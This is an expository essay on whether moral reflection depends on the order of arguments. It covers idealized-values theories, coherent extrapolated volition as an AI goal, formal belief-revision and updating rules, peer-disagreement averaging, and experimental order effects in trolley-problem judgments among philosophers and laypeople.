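# Order-Independence in Moral Reflection: What Belief Revision Theory Can Require and What It Costs

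## Moral reflection, idealized values and the rules for changing one's mind

Moral reflection means examining and revising one's own values. A person who reflects responds to a series of inputs, such as arguments, descriptions of cases, facts and experiences. The order of these inputs may affect which values the person ends up with. A rule for changing one's mind is order-independent (logicians also say commutative) if the same inputs lead to the same result in any order.

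Mira, an invented person, hears two arguments about what she owes to strangers. In the first, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that anyone who can pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond ought to do it, even if their clothes get wet. He adds that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries ought to give up luxuries to save children abroad. The second argument is that a parent who gave a stranger's child the same weight as their own would not understand what loving a child is, so close ties are reasons in their own right.

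If Mira hears Singer's argument first, she comes to think that only the size of the need matters. The argument from close ties then sounds to her like a clever defence of favouritism, and she gives away much of her income. If she hears the argument from close ties first, she accepts those ties as basic. Singer's argument then persuades her only that she owes strangers something once her family is secure, and she gives a modest sum. In both cases she hears the same arguments and makes no logical error, but she ends up with different values.

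A final view is path-dependent when it depends on the route taken to reach it. The order of inputs is one part of that route. The view can also depend on chance events and on which inputs are selected, for example which books Mira's friends happen to own.

### Idealizing views of value

On one family of philosophical views, a great deal depends on the outcome of reflection, so the difference between the two Miras matters. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 set out the reasoning behind these views in 2013. Perhaps what is good for a person is whatever they desire. But someone may want to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it holds bleach. So perhaps the good is what they would desire if fully informed. That doesn't quite work either, because a person going to the cinema has reason to look up the session times, while a fully informed version of them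 already knows the times and has no wish to look. The usual repair is to ask what the idealized version would advise the actual person to pursue.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 trace the idea of idealized values from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton in 1986. The versions differ in their idealization procedure, the way they improve a person's information and reasoning to find what that person would then value. Rawls asked for careful reflection on what it would be like to carry out each plan of life. Harsanyi added the greatest possible care in reasoning and a suitable state of mind.

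The idea of idealized values is attractive partly because it lets people be wrong about their own values even if there are no moral facts "out there". *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry from the online encyclopedia Arbital, which has much material on AI, gives a test for any such view: it should imply that a pill that made someone approve of murder would not make murder right. In the entry's version of the procedure, the person knows more, has considered more arguments, and has better self-understanding and self-control.

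Many of these procedures resemble reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising general principles and judgments about cases in light of each other until they agree. In the wide version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry treats as standard, the person must also have considered a very broad range of rival principles, arguments and background theories.

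David Sobel raised an objection in 1994 that comes close to the problem of order. Sobel argued that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to live another without bias. The most plausible remedy Sobel could find was amnesia, where the idealized judge lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. In effect, the amnesia would remove the influence of order, since the judge would begin every life in the same state. Sobel didn't think it would work, because a judge who suddenly remembers all those lives has a new perspective and may be unable to assess any of them as it seemed from inside, and because the process might drive the judge insane.

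Muehlhauser and crazy88 prefer a different model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It simulates many versions of the person, developed along different paths from different starting times, and lets some of them vote and trade in a parliament. This model accepts path dependence and tries to resolve the resulting differences through bargaining. The difficulty is then how to choose the members, because if most possible paths lead to madness, most members of a parliament drawn at random will be mad.

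### Coherent extrapolated volition

The subject's main connection to AI is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give to an extremely powerful AI. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition*, as opposed to his decision, is for box B.

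The proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), extends this to humanity. The AI should work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It should then act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point that could replace itself with something else if the extrapolated people wanted that.

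Yudkowsky uses *spread* to mean unpredictability in the extrapolation. For example, Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Sensitivity to the order of arguments would presumably show up as spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down safely.

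Yudkowsky also expected that the starting point might affect the end point. Different reasonable definitions of volition could lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. Even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window or a science fiction novel might change the outcome. In the 2004 text, he accepts any of these outcomes, so long as the future is a good place to live.

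If a first attempt at extrapolation gives no coherent answer, Yudkowsky would allow one alternative order of evaluation. This is the order of steps in the calculation, not the order of arguments. If the second attempt also fails, he would conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. The search has to stay small because a programmer free to try many procedures could keep going until one gave an answer they liked.

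Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete almost as soon as it was written, so its details deserve less weight than the general idea. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, bases the target on what most existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly. It reserves the proposal for a later AI, on the grounds that nobody is likely to get something so complicated right the first time.

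The phrase "all the arguments" specifies a collection but not an order, so if Mira's case is at all typical, it doesn't pick out a single extrapolated person. Arbital discusses a small version of this problem, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask what this person would want after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains this, the helper should fall back on something simpler, such as offering all three toppings at once. That seems right for pizza, but it is less clear what the simple fallback would be when the question is what to value in general.

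### Three statements about order

Several writers on idealized values have said that the order of reflection may matter. The computer engineer Wei Dai wrote in 2013 that nobody knows whether a given person's moral judgments would ever settle into a stable and coherent set. The person might reach any of several equilibria, depending on the order of the arguments, or none, if their conclusions keep changing as they reconsider the same arguments. Dai therefore objected to speaking of "the" reflective equilibrium and suggested speaking of a set of eventual equilibria, which could be empty.

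The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person who eventually learns every fact, reads every novel and has every experience may still end up with very different values depending on which came first, because full information determines what they have encountered by the end but not the order. Ordinary life often works like this. A chance meeting leads to a move to another city, new friends and new books, and so to new values. Carlsmith also describes cases in which a novel or a pleasure machine converts whoever tries it, which raise the separate problem of which changes to trust. He treats convergence as an open empirical question, but tentatively guesses that individual deliberators are fairly sensitive to where they start.

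Lukas Gloor comes closer to describing a mechanism in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, which lists ordering effects among the judgment calls that anyone designing a reflection procedure would face. If a person grows more attached to their principles each time they reach equilibrium, given what they have considered so far, then principles adopted early will have been strengthened several times before a late rival appears. Gloor imagines testing for such effects by simulating copies of oneself, for instance one who reads Singer or Derek Parfit before the blog LessWrong and one who reads them after it. If small differences in the set-up led the copies to confident and very different conclusions, Gloor would say that the person's values are *under-defined*, meaning that no unique set of values is theirs.

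These are claims about what could happen. Dai and Carlsmith offer no measurements, and Gloor only sketches a mechanism, so they establish that convergence needs an argument but don't show how often convergence fails.

### Reflection without an independent truth

How much a failure of order-independence would matter depends on what reflection is supposed to find. If two people count the apples on a table from opposite ends and get six and seven, at least one of them has miscounted. A moral realist, who holds that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, can say the same about the two Miras. At least one of them has gone wrong, and we should trust Mira's reflection less because its result depends on order. That may be a serious practical problem, but it is the same problem we have with any unreliable way of finding something out.

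On an idealizing view, something is valuable for Mira because the procedure yields it, so there is no separate answer to check the two results against. Arbital, which also uses the comparison with counting apples, holds that what is right, for a given speaker at a given moment, is a fixed logical quantity, namely the output of extrapolating that speaker's mind. But this presupposes that the extrapolation has one output. If it has two, depending on order, someone must specify the order before there is any fixed quantity, and it is hard to see what could justify the choice except another of Mira's values.

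One reply is that a little indeterminacy is harmless, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to this reply, doubts that many plausible idealized versions of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible. A conclusion that nearly all of them share can guide action even where they disagree about much else. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that CEV needs less precision than a theory of value. A definition of the good has to cover every case, but CEV is a technique for informing an AI, so it only has to be accurate enough to produce a good outcome.

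I think both replies work where the orders mostly agree.

They help less in a case like Mira's, where the disagreement is about how she should spend much of her income. They also leave whoever chooses the order of the inputs with some power over the result. With CEV that would be the programmers, and Yudkowsky wanted them to have no larger vote than anyone else. Gloor points out that even an AI adviser designed for neutrality would have to choose how to word its advice.

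### Two ways to describe a change of mind

Formal theories of belief change make these questions more exact. They are written in two main languages, both developed by philosophers and logicians for factual beliefs. Whether their rules also suit values is a further question.

The first language uses credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The basic rule is strict conditioning, which applies when a person learns some proposition *E* with certainty. Their new credence in any hypothesis *H* is their old credence in *H* given *E*:

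new P(*H*) = old P(*H* and *E*) / old P(*E*)

Suppose Mira is deciding whether to eat fish, and her credence that fish feel pain is 0.4. Two findings would bear on this. One is that injured fish behave more normally after a painkiller, and the other is that fish lack a brain region involved in human pain. Here is how she might divide 100 points of credence among the possibilities (the numbers are invented):

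| | Fish feel pain | Fish do not feel pain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both findings are true | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Only the painkiller finding is true | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Only the brain finding is true | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Neither finding is true | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If Mira learns the painkiller finding, she strikes out the two rows in which it is false. That leaves 50 points, 30 of them in the "feel pain" column, so her credence rises to 0.6. If she then learns the brain finding, only the top row remains, and her credence falls to 12/24, or 0.5. If she learns the findings in the other order, her credence first drops to 16/52, about 0.31, and then rises to 0.5. Her final credence is the same in both cases because the order in which she strikes out rows doesn't affect which rows remain.

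The table also helps show what went wrong with the arguments about strangers. One finding can change the significance of another without making order matter, because Mira's starting credences already settle what each finding supports, alone or in combination. So the first argument's effect on how she heard the second can't by itself explain why the two orders gave different results. Something must also have happened that strict conditioning does not allow, such as the first argument changing the ratios between the numbers in the surviving rows.

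However, strict conditioning applies only when Mira is certain of each input, and it cannot restore a row once she has struck it out. If a later input contradicts an earlier one, the formula requires dividing by zero.

The second language, belief revision, deals with contradiction directly. It represents a state of belief as a set of accepted sentences, usually together with everything that follows from them. A revision operator is a rule that takes such a state and a new sentence and returns a new state. If the new sentence is consistent with the old ones, the person adds it and draws the consequences, but if it conflicts with them, the person has to reject at least one sentence.

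Suppose Mira accepts that killing any animal for food is wrong and that oysters are animals. These beliefs imply that killing oysters for food is wrong, but she then comes to accept that it isn't. She can't consistently keep all of these beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine whether she should give up the general principle or the claim about oysters. The revision operator determines which she gives up, typically using a ranking of how firmly she holds each belief or how plausible she finds each possibility.

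Many of these theories include the success postulate, which requires the person to believe the newest sentence after revising. Suppose the two inputs are "killing oysters for food is wrong" and "killing oysters for food is not wrong". Under this postulate, Mira ends up believing whichever she received last.

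## What order-independence requires, and why one might want it

Write *K* for a person's state before an input, and *K* ∗ *a* for their state after they respond to input *a*. The rule they follow is order-independent if, for every state *K* and every pair of inputs *a* and *b*,

(*K* ∗ *a*) ∗ *b* = (*K* ∗ *b*) ∗ *a*

Although the equation is stated for two inputs, it guarantees order-independence for any number. A sequence of arguments can be put into any order by repeatedly swapping two neighbours, so if no swap changes the result, no reordering does. This works only because the equation holds for every state, including those a person reaches partway through the sequence.

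The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg distinguishes three versions of the requirement, which differ in what they count as an input. In the first, an input is a proposition the person learns with certainty. Strict conditioning satisfies this version, as Mira's table of findings about fish illustrated.

In the second version, an input is an instruction to assign a certain credence. Suppose Mira receives the instructions "set your credence that fish feel pain to 0.7" and "set it to 0.3". If she obeys each in turn, she ends up with whichever number came last, so no rule that obeys such instructions can be order-independent. This may not be a defect, since whoever chose the second number may already have taken the first into account.

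In the third version, an input is an experience, such as the sight of a hooked fish thrashing on a deck. The same sight might move Mira's credence to 0.7 if she has read nothing about fish, but only to 0.5 if she has just heard a lecture on reflexes. A rule can therefore fail the second version and pass the third. Marc Lange used this difference to defend Jeffrey conditioning. Arguments and cases seem closer to experiences than to instructions, because a case like Singer's pond doesn't come with a number for Mira to adopt.

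Order-independence could require only that a person's final view be the same, or also that everything guiding their later changes of mind be the same. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe someone who receives an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam. In their model, a message can change both what a person believes about the world and how far they trust its source. Two people could then have the same credence that the acquaintance needs money but trust the sender to different degrees, so the next email would lead them to different credences. If order-independence is to hold through a long course of reflection, it has to apply to everything that guides later revision, including trust in sources, as well as to the final view.

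### Convergence and batches

Order-independence requires that a person with given starting beliefs reach the same conclusion whichever order the evidence comes in. It doesn't imply that people who start with different beliefs will end up agreeing. If Mira's brother divides his 100 points differently, with 3 points for "both findings are true and fish feel pain" and 21 for "both findings are true and they do not", he will end with a probability of 3/24, or 0.125, that fish feel pain, while she ends with 0.5. Each of them reaches their own answer in either order. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* reports the stronger result that two ideally rational people can move further apart as they learn the same evidence, and that even an endless stream of shared evidence isn't guaranteed to prevent this.

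Convergence in the long run is also different from order-independence. Someone might estimate how often a coin lands heads by averaging the tosses so far, but counting the first toss twice. After any finite number of tosses, the order can affect the estimate, though the effect fades and the estimate approaches the truth. This is good enough for a coin, which can be tossed many times. But a person reflecting on their values may meet only a few dozen important arguments, so an effect that takes ten thousand arguments to fade could still influence their conclusions.

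A third property is independence from how information is divided into batches. The economist Martin Cripps (2019), in *Divisible Updating*, calls an updating rule *divisible* if a person who receives two pieces of information ends up with the same credences whether they update on both at once or on one after the other.

Cripps illustrates how this property can fail with someone waiting for a bus who doesn't know whether the service is good or bad. After each minute without a bus, a cautious person might move only halfway from their old credence to the one Bayes's rule recommends. (Bayes's rule is the formula for strict conditioning when one knows how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence.) Suppose a minute without a bus has probability 0.2 if the service is good and 0.8 if it is bad, and the person starts with credence 0.5 that it is good. After one empty minute, Bayes's rule recommends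 0.2, so they move to 0.35. After a second, they move to about 0.23. Someone who also starts at 0.5 but arrives then, learns that no bus has come for two minutes, and applies the halfway rule once will be at about 0.28. Both minutes brought the same news, so its order can't explain the difference.

If a rule is divisible, it is also order-independent, since "both *a* and *b*" is the same information as "both *b* and *a*". But an order-independent rule need not be divisible. Someone who adds one point for each argument they hear separately, but only one point for a pair they hear together, gets the same total in any order but a different total if the arguments are grouped differently. Cripps shows that the two properties are equivalent in his setting, but his version of order-independence also covers the case where a person gets a full report and then hears part of it again.

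He then asks which rules are divisible, given three further conditions. Uninformative evidence must leave credences alone. The names of the possible results must not matter, only their probabilities. And from at least one starting point, the person must be able to reach every possible set of credences that rules nothing out, with different evidence leading to different credences. Cripps proves that a rule meets all four conditions exactly when it works in three steps. The person translates their credences into a second set, the "shadow" credences, by some fixed one-to-one translation *F*. They update the shadow credences by Bayes's rule, and then they translate the result back:

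new credences = *F*⁻¹(Bayes update of *F*(old credences))

Order and batching drop out because Bayes's rule multiplies odds, and a product doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its factors.

Bayes's rule belongs to this class, with a translation that changes nothing. So do rules that overreact or underreact to evidence in a regular way. Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. From even odds, Bayes's rule gives odds of 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8. One of Cripps's rules raises the factor of 4 to a fixed power before multiplying. A power of 1/2 gives a credence of 0.67, and a power of 2 gives 0.94. Another translation swaps the credences of two possibilities, which produces what Cripps calls *bad Bayesian* updating. The order of the evidence still makes no difference, but the person takes evidence for each possibility as evidence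 for the other, and with enough evidence becomes sure of the wrong one.

Singling out Bayes's rule requires excluding these, and the conditions Cripps adds to do so are not about order. In an earlier version of the paper, Cripps (2018) adds the condition that a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might have after the evidence, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The later version uses weaker conditions when there are at least three possibilities: the rule must be continuous, it must treat conclusive evidence as conclusive, and the person must never be able to tell in advance that their credences will drift in a certain direction whatever they observe.

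### The argument from total evidence

The usual case for order-independence is a short argument:

1. The same total evidence supports the same conclusion.
2. The order in which evidence arrives is not usually part of the evidence.
3. So the order should not usually make a difference to the conclusion.

Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, illustrates the appeal of order-independence with a dogmatist who reasons that because some hypothesis is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignores that evidence. Suppose the dogmatist starts with no opinion and consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree. The dogmatist will believe whichever authority they visit first, even if they chose that one because the office was closer to home, and they may know this about themselves. It is hard to see how the location of an office could justify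 the belief.

Cripps adds another reason to want order-independence. Suppose our cautious bus passenger gets two reports, one four times as probable if the service is good and one four times as probable if it is bad. Together the reports are equally probable either way, so they carry no information about the service. Yet if the passenger starts at 0.5 and moves halfway each time, they finish at about 0.52 when the bad news comes first and 0.48 when the good news does. Over a long enough series, Cripps notes, someone with such a rule might treat worthless evidence as arbitrarily strong. The 2018 version also stresses a practical benefit, which is that a person with a divisible rule needs to remember only their current credences.

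The first premise has critics. Georgi Gardiner (2013), in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, notes that anyone who lets order matter while the evidence stays the same must reject the uniqueness thesis, which says that a body of evidence makes at most one credence in a given claim rational. That thesis is controversial, but the argument depends only on a weaker claim. Mira and her brother may weigh evidence by different reasonable standards, so long as each of them gets one answer when applying one set of standards to one body of evidence.

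A harder problem is to say what a person's total evidence includes. Kelly discusses experiments in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies and tended to move further apart. He thinks this is partly because people search harder for flaws and rival explanations when a study goes against what they already believe. So someone who reads a favourable study first, and is convinced, will look for another way to explain the unfavourable one, and may well find a good one. If they had read the studies in reverse order, they would have looked for another way to explain the favourable one instead.

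Kelly says that the two orders leave this reader with the same *narrow* evidence, the data, but with different *broad* evidence, which also includes the explanations they have thought of. How strongly data support a hypothesis does depend on which rival hypotheses one is aware of. So he keeps the principle that order makes no difference, applies it to broad evidence, and concludes that the reader may be reasonable in either case.

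This defence makes the principle much weaker. If the Mira who hears Singer first then looks for flaws in the argument from close ties and finds some, the two Miras no longer have the same total evidence. Neither has violated the principle, yet they still disagree about how much money to give away. As a partial remedy, Kelly suggests that people who know about this habit should be less confident of the views that have probably benefited from it, which tend to be the ones they started with.

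The second premise is only that order is *usually* not evidence, and there are exceptions. A driver who sees a traffic light red and then green may go, but one who sees it green and then red has to stop, because the light changes. The natural fix is to include the time of each observation in the input. The evidence then includes the order of the events, and the order in which someone learns about them doesn't matter. Someone who receives two photographs, one showing a red light at 9:00 and the other showing it green at 9:01, can look at them in either order and reach the same conclusion about the light at 9:01.

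This repair could make the requirement empty. If every input came with a label saying when the person met it, no two orders would contain the same inputs, and every rule would satisfy the requirement. So a label should count only when it indicates something relevant. If a friend always opens with the argument they consider strongest, Mira can learn from the order which argument that is, and treat the friend's opinion as another input. But she learns nothing about strangers or families from which of two books lay on top of the pile.

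The argument also takes for granted that the inputs are evidence of something, which is less clear for values than for traffic lights.

### Splitting the difference with several peers

The requirement has mattered in the debate about peer disagreement. A peer here is someone you consider as likely as yourself to be right about a question. On one popular view, when you find that a peer disagrees with you, you should move your credence halfway towards theirs.

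Suppose Mira has a credence of 0.8 in some claim and meets two peers, one at 0.2 and one at 0.6.

| Order of meetings | After the first peer | After the second peer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, then 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.6, then 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Mira ends up thinking the claim more likely than not in one order and less likely than not in the other. Gardiner, who works through similar cases, explains that earlier credences become more diluted because they go through more rounds of averaging. In this example, the last peer's credence has a weight of one half, while the first peer's and Mira's have a quarter each. With ten peers, Mira's original credence would have a weight of less than a thousandth. If she moved less than halfway toward each peer, the weights would change but would still depend on the order.

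Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, had described a different failure of order-independence, in which the result depends on whether one averages with a peer before or after conditioning on ordinary evidence. Two peers are sure that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One has a credence of 0.8 that it always lands heads, and the other 0.2. If they compare views first, both move to 0.5, then to 0.667 after seeing the coin land heads. If they see the toss first, they move to 0.889 and 0.333, and splitting the difference gives 0.611. Wilson finds that only ignoring the other person or deferring to them completely avoids this conflict. Complete deference doesn't help with Gardiner's problem, though, because someone who defers to each peer in turn ends up agreeing with the last.

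One reply is that the evidence differs between the two orders. Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, gives the example of two detectives who can compare their views on a murder either before or after each interviews the gardener. A disagreement before the interviews shows that at least one of them has misjudged the original evidence, while a disagreement afterwards shows that at least one has misjudged the evidence as a whole, including the interview. These are different pieces of information, and Weber thinks the second is usually worth more. The reply fits Wilson's coin better than Mira's two peers, who report 0.2 and 0.6 whichever of them she meets first.

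Gardiner considers a version of the reply that would cover successive peers. A large gap between two credences may itself be a reason to doubt the other person's judgment, and the sizes of the gaps depend on the order. But the order still matters when all the gaps are small. Starting from 0.5, meeting a peer at 0.4 and then one at 0.6 gives 0.525, while the reverse order gives 0.475, and hardly anyone would stop treating a person as a peer over differences this small.

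A better repair is to average everyone at once. For Mira that gives (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.53, in either order. She can get the same answer one meeting at a time if she keeps count of how many people's opinions her credence already includes and weights it accordingly. After meeting the peer at 0.2, she has a credence of 0.5 and a count of two, so the peer at 0.6 takes her to (2 × 0.5 + 0.6)/3, again about 0.53. Her state must therefore include the count as well as her credence.

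Gardiner thinks this repair has serious drawbacks. Mira would also have to know how many people her peers had consulted, and who they were, to avoid counting anyone twice. People don't seem to do anything like this when they disagree. An idealized reasoner with a perfect memory could keep such records, so the need for them seems a weaker objection to using the method in an idealization procedure. But Gardiner also worries that the opinions of people Mira has never met could swamp her own assessment of the evidence, and that worry would remain.

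### A rule that ignores everything

The simplest order-independent rule is never to change one's mind. If *K* ∗ *a* = *K* for every input, both sides of the defining equation equal *K*. Under this rule, Mira would hear Singer's argument and the argument from close ties, in either order, and keep giving what she gave before. Cripps notes that "complete dogmatism" is one of many rules that pass his divisibility test, and he needs a separate condition to exclude it.

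Requiring some response to evidence isn't enough either, since the bad Bayesian responds to all of it in the wrong direction. Cripps credits a referee with a subtler case, a divisible rule under which anyone who starts with a credence below one half doubles it, updates the result by Bayes's rule, and halves it again. Someone who starts at 0.4 will rise to 0.47 on evidence four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and to 0.49 on a second piece just as strong. They would look open-minded to an observer, since they respond to each argument in the right direction and the order never matters, but no amount of evidence could bring them to think the claim more likely true than false.

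## How the order of cases changes people's moral judgments

People don't seem to follow an order-independent rule when they judge moral cases. Most of the evidence comes from the trolley problem, a family of invented cases about killing one person to save several. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading toward five people, and someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path, which will kill him. Most people accept flipping the switch and reject pushing the man, but they judge Switch more harshly if they have just judged Push.

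Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophical training protects people from this effect. They gave pairs of cases, in varying order, to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. Some pairs resembled Switch and Push. In others, the two cases differed only in luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl), or contrasted doing harm with allowing it (snatching away a drowning person's life vest, or failing to offer them one). The table gives the share of each group that rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad.

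| Group | Switch first | Push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

In every group, more people treated the two cases alike when Push came first, because many of them then condemned both actions. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Order had opposite effects in the two pairs of cases that compared doing harm with allowing it.

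At the end, participants gave their opinion of some general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine is the traditional explanation of why one may flip the switch but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted it if they had seen Switch before Push, and 46% if they had seen Push first. The order of the luck cases mattered too. 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among specialists in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

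Non-philosophers' opinions of the doctrine didn't follow this pattern, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them never noticed how it related to the cases. Training may therefore have made the philosophers more vulnerable in this respect. They knew which principle would fit the judgments they had just made, and some apparently accepted it for that reason.

### Reflection, familiarity and expertise

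Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the effect, since the philosophers might have answered carelessly or never made up their minds about these cases. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, a case in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

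Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The effect size *d* in the table below is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

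The participants with the extra instructions reflected for longer, taking a median of 98 seconds over the first case against 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two cases the same. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that order affected these participants less.

The order of the cases affected philosophers familiar with the issues at least as much as it affected other philosophers. This was true of the 77% who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and the 20% who considered themselves experts on them. Among professors who specialize in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For all other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since there were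 only about a hundred of them, but it doesn't support the idea that order affects specialists less.

The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 but otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers who saw this kind of case first, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Everyone then saw a similar case with the opposite wording, and their second answers stayed closer to their first than we would expect from the new wording alone.

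In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds it odd that such effects occur in philosophers. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember what they think and report it, whichever case comes first. If some philosophers don't, Rini suggests, they may never have formed a view, or their view may fluctuate. Neither would harm moral philosophy much, provided philosophers build their theories only on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident and stable over time. This is a reasonable defence, but it requires people to know which of their judgments are stable. In the 2015 study, philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less affected by order than the rest. They may have misunderstood the question, and a better test would ask the same people about the same cases months apart.

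Later work on expertise has produced more mixed results. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five effects of wording and context on moral philosophers and laypeople. They kept the order of the cases fixed, so their results bear more on expertise in general than on order. Across all cases, framing affected both groups' answers. The effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance. In a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers toward one, only laypeople responded significantly to whether the question mentioned saving or killing, although Wiegmann concedes that this result would not survive a correction for the number of tests. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage with some irrelevant factors, but that experiments are needed to identify which ones.

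### Why judgments of Switch move more

Judgments of diverting the trolley depend on order much more than judgments of pushing the man do. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same asymmetry in earlier studies. In one, by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when that case came first and 78% when it followed the footbridge case, while just under half accepted pushing the man in either order. Wiegmann and colleagues proposed that people carry a judgment over to the next case when they have condemned the first action, would otherwise judge the second more favourably, and see the two as similar.

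To test this, they put three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only slightly from its neighbours. Fifty people in Göttingen judged all five, half starting from Push and half from Switch, on a scale from 1 (the agent should not act at all) to 6 (the agent absolutely should). The average for Push was 2.16 in both orders. The average for Switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. A majority (68%) favoured diverting the train when Switch came first, but only 32% did when it came last.

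The individual answers help to explain the averages, because people who started with a "no" were more likely to keep giving that answer than people who started with a "yes". Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 also rejected Switch four cases later. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, 11 rejected Push when they reached it.

The asymmetry is probably not complete. In the 2015 data, about 700 people judged Push, and they rated it slightly less harshly when it came second. A study with 25 people in each group could easily miss an effect that small.

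Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to give reasons for prohibiting something, but seldom for permitting it. Someone who condemns Push may think "you must not kill an innocent person", and then notice that the same principle rules out Switch. Someone who starts by accepting Switch may not have thought of any principle to apply to Push. Lanteri and colleagues favour an emotional explanation, in which pushing a man to his death provokes a strong aversion that lingers and affects the next judgment. When Push comes second, calm reasoning about numbers in Switch does little to weaken that aversion.

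Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann offer a third explanation, based on the causal paths in each case. In Switch, one path leads from the action to the rescue of the five and another to the death of the one. Push has a single path, which runs through the man's death to the rescue. People who have just judged Push have the path from action to death in mind, and they can find a matching path in Switch. If they judge Switch first, they have in mind a path from action to rescue with no death on it, and Push has no such path.

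In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) tried to decide between the emotional and causal explanations. They first repeated the standard comparison with 162 people. Participants again judged Switch less acceptable after Push (*d* = 0.60), but the order had no detectable effect on judgments of Push. They then replaced the victims with teacups. In one case, someone can divert a toy train so that it breaks one cup instead of five. In the other, someone can save five cups by throwing a sixth at a toy truck. Few people feel horror at a broken cup, so if the emotional explanation is right, the effect should vanish.

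The order effect remained when Mihailov and colleagues asked 311 people what the agent should do. Diverting the train became less acceptable after the throwing case (*d* = 0.45), as the causal explanation predicts. But throwing the cup also became more acceptable after the diverting case (*d* = 0.27), which the causal explanation does not predict. When they asked 333 other people whether the agent had violated a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no detectable difference. Mihailov and colleagues think the results favour the causal account over the emotional one, but admit that they can't explain the symmetrical effect. People may adjust any two similar judgments to make them more consistent, changing the less firmly held one more. Both judgments could have moved here because few people have firm views about throwing teacups, whereas people do have firm views about pushing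 men off bridges.

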